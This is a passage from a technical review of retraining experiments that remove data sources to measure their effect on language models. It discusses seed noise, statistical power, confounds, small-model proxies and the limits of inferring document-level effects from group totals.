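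For the larger model and the FineWeb-Edu corpus, accuracy on the target benchmarks averaged 64.64% with this method and 62.80% with random selection. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.21 and 0.09 points, so the gain of 1.84 points was about 14 standard errors. On four other benchmarks the gain was 0.76 points, or a little over two standard errors.

Kim and colleagues compared selection methods and did not remove any source. They also chose data to improve the same benchmarks they used to measure success, which makes a large effect more likely. Their experiment shows that three seeds can be enough when a change in the data is large and well targeted, but removing one source of 20 may not be that kind of change.

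*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a more mixed result from three seeds. Models with three billion parameters were trained with or without an initial stage on artificial strings of matched brackets. The bracket stage raised average benchmark scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The baseline scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, so the gain varied less than the baseline, which suggests that pairing by seed did cancel some noise here. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect changed sign between seeds, ranging from −0.3 to +0.9. The same data can have a clear effect on one output and an undetectable effect on another, so how reliably a group's effect can be measured depends on the output.

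### Experiments that remove a source

Few experiments both remove real sources and repeat the pretraining. The best example is *DataDecide* (2025), in which Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes with three seeds. They used one corpus, Dolma 1.7, in full and in four reduced versions: without code, without code and mathematics, without Reddit, and without Flan, a collection of instructions. At the largest size, one billion parameters, all three runs finished. Pretraining for the whole project took about 820,000 GPU hours.

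The standard deviation between runs at that size reached two points of accuracy for some corpora on most tasks. With that much noise and three runs per arm, removing a source would have to change a task's accuracy by about 4.6 points for the effect to be reliably detectable. Magnusson and colleagues built the collection to find out which small experiments predict good corpora, but they released all the models. Anyone could therefore use them to estimate four LOGO effects, with their seed noise, and compare these with computed attribution scores without training anything new.

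Repeated runs measure the noise of leaving out a group only if they repeat the training stage that the group was removed from. *Topology Only Pre-Training* (2023) pretrains models on networks such as social graphs, leaving out each of five datasets in turn, and then fine-tunes each model ten times on each of several tasks. When the dataset of Twitch users' networks was left out, performance on a task about molecules fell almost to chance. All ten fine-tuning runs started from the same pretrained model, so they measure the noise of fine-tuning but cannot show whether the drop came from the missing dataset or from an unlucky pretraining run.

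*SCOPE* (2026) removes groups during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a finished one. The experimenters trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on four domains of tasks, then trained four variants that each left out one domain. Leaving out long-form question answering lowered the average score by 3.0 points, and leaving out writing lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, by 8.1 points.

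The full mixture also beat the best reduced one, by 0.24 points after the first round of training and 1.55 after the third. *SCOPE* interprets this as the domains reinforcing each other. But with one variant per domain, the growing lead could also come from one run that happened to go well, since the three rounds build on each other and are not independent repeats. The 8.1-point drop is much harder to explain as noise.

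Rerunning only the end of training takes less compute than repeating the whole run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) takes a model with 1.6 billion parameters at 90% of its training and completes the last 10% three times on different data. This uses as much compute as 1.2 full runs, instead of three. Across the three models, the standard deviation was 0.1 to 0.9 points for scores on single tasks and 0.1 points for the average over ten tasks. Because the models share the first 90% of their training, these figures are better read as a lower limit on seed noise.

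### What else changes when a source is removed

Even with unlimited seeds, a removal experiment measures more than the effect of the source's content. The models in *Topology Only Pre-Training* that lacked one dataset had 20% less pretraining data, so part of any drop could come from quantity alone. If training stays the same length, as in *DataDecide*, other data must replace the removed source. If that source made up 20% of the tokens, the share of every other source rises by a quarter, and the experiment measures the effect of replacing one source with more of the others.

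Either choice can be right, depending on the question. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish removing data, changing its weight and replacing the mixture, and argue that an estimate for one action doesn't justify another. A publisher who asks what a model would lose without the publisher's archive needs to specify what data the developer would have used instead.

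Removing a source changes both the content and the amount of training data. To separate these effects, the experimenter can also train models after removing a random sample of the same size from across all sources, then subtract the effect of removing that sample from the effect of removing the source. If the sources are all the same size, they can share one control, so the 20-source experiment would need 22 conditions instead of 21.

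The training settings can matter as much as the amount of data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on two versions of a web corpus, one with stricter removal of duplicates. Raising the learning rate slightly changed which version was better, from the original to the stricter one. The experiment used three seeds, so noise is unlikely to explain the reversal. Each dataset has its own best learning rate, so a LOGO experiment that keeps the rate fixed mixes the effect of removing a source with the effect of using a rate that no longer suits the data. More seeds would make the combined measurement more precise but would not separate the two effects.

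### Few groups and shared models

A researcher may want to use the retrained models to check a cheaper attribution method, by correlating its group scores with the measured effects. Having few groups then becomes a problem in itself. If the scores and effects are unrelated, a Spearman correlation over k groups has a standard error of

1/√(k − 1),

which is 0.33 for ten groups and 0.23 for 20. With ten groups, a single correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A high correlation is uncertain too. If the data are roughly normal, a Pearson correlation of 0.9 over ten groups is compatible with true values from about 0.62 to 0.98.

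Averaging over many queries doesn't solve the problem, because the queries all rely on the same few retrained models, as in the GUDA oracle, and the same ten groups. With 2,000 independent queries, the standard error of the average correlation over ten groups would fall to 0.007. But if the chance errors in any two queries' correlations were correlated at 0.1, the standard error could not fall below 0.105, however many queries there were.

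How much noise queries share depends on the length of training. In Jordan's experiment, errors on different images were nearly independent across long training runs. After four epochs, the standard deviation of test accuracy across runs was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 that independent errors would produce. The variance was more than six times as large, so averaging over the 10,000 test images reduced noise only as much as averaging over about 1,500 independent ones would. Language models are often trained on each document only once or a few times, so they may be closer to the short runs.

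Using more questions does not reliably reduce this uncertainty for language models either. Heineman and colleagues found that a benchmark of 33,000 machine-written questions was noisier than 300 questions from ARC Easy. For group attribution, retraining with more seeds and including more groups are more reliable, but both draw on the same budget, and smaller groups also have smaller effects.

### Small models as substitutes

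Most researchers can't retrain a large model even 21 times, so they use small ones. In *DataDecide*, the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 44 runs with 150 million. At the smaller size, the whole 105-run experiment would take less compute than three of the larger runs.

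Savings on this scale can remove most of the seed noise, but they introduce a systematic error if a source affects small and large models differently. Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking corpora with 150-million-parameter models predicted the better of two corpora at a billion parameters about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some wrong predictions reflect noise and others reflect real changes in order, and they note that the two are hard to tell apart. Predictions about removing a source would probably be less accurate, because two mixtures that share 19 of 20 sources differ much less than two separate corpora.

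Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) reported more optimistic results in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models on ten datasets, six of them drawn from single sources such as Wikipedia, and compared the losses of small models with those of a 760-million-parameter reference model. Losses generally agreed well even when the small model used 175 times less compute. With 370 times less, agreement was noticeably weaker on two of the six test sets, the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA. Agreement on individual test questions was high for most of HellaSwag but lower for SQuAD. A small model can therefore adequately predict how a source affects average loss while poorly predicting how it affects a particular answer.

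Wang and colleagues propose training small models with a very low learning rate to make their rankings less dependent on settings. Over 23 versions of training data, this raised the rank correlation between a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and a carefully tuned model with a billion to above 0.95. Their explanation starts from one step of gradient descent on training loss L with learning rate η. The validation loss changes by about

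−η ∇L_val · ∇L + (η²/2) ∇Lᵀ H_val ∇L,

where H_val is the Hessian of the validation loss. When η is tiny, only the first term matters, and datasets rank by how well their gradients align with the validation gradient.

This may be a good way to choose data, but it would bias an evaluation of attribution methods. The first term is nearly what TracIn computes, and it is additive across examples. A retraining check in this regime would favour gradient-based scores. It would also suppress the interactions between sources, which make summed scores fail in ordinary training.

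Fine-tuning experiments also change the question, because they measure what a source adds to a model that has already learned from other data. Matlin and colleagues point out that data that helped form an ability can become redundant later, while other data becomes useful only once the model has learned the prerequisites. A source with no effect in fine-tuning could therefore have been essential in pretraining.

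### From a verified group to its members

A common argument for trusting group scores more than single-example scores is that researchers can check group scores. The check shows roughly how much removing a particular group changes a particular output under a given training recipe.

The claim is weaker when the score comes from an attribution method and retraining only validates it. The researcher has already measured the effects of the 20 sources by retraining, so their computed scores are no longer needed. The method is useful for groups that nobody has retrained without, but its accuracy on those groups has to be extrapolated from the 20 cases. This is reasonable when the new groups resemble the old ones in size, coherence and redundancy.

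The check gives almost no information about individual documents, as in the earlier example of credit swapped within a group. Even if all effects were exactly additive, 20 perfectly measured totals would place only 20 constraints on a million unknown document effects. Inferring individual facts from group totals is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. Matlin and colleagues warn that broad groups can hide opposing effects, so a source with no measurable effect may still contain documents that matter.

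Coalson and colleagues tried to make a language model with 160 million parameters less toxic. Removing the 10% of training documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting text. Much of the toxicity came from small clusters of tokens inside otherwise harmless documents, and penalising those clusters during training cut it by a factor of four to ten. The document removals were valid experiments, but documents were too coarse a unit to locate the cause.

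A researcher can also verify the effects of smaller parts of a group by splitting it and retraining without each part, but the number of training runs needed rises quickly as the parts shrink. Suppose a coherent source of 50,000 documents has an effect of 5σ, spread evenly over the documents. The table gives the number of seeds per arm needed for an 80% chance of detecting each part's effect.

| Part removed | Effect | Seeds per arm |
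|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 5σ | 1 |
| A quarter (12,500 documents) | 1.25σ | 10 |
| A sixteenth (3,125 documents) | 0.31σ | 160 |
| One document | 0.0001σ | 1.6 billion |

The retraining budget therefore limits how small a unit retraining can verify, and for most sources that unit will be much larger than a document. The exception is an effect that comes from a single document. The half containing that document would keep the full 5σ effect, so about 16 rounds of halving, with a few runs in each, would find it. This search fails if redundant copies of the document fall in different halves.

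A single-example score is hard to check, but that isn't evidence that it is wrong. A high LDS on random subsets is some evidence for a method's scores as a whole, and researchers can test individual scores by planting an example with a known effect.
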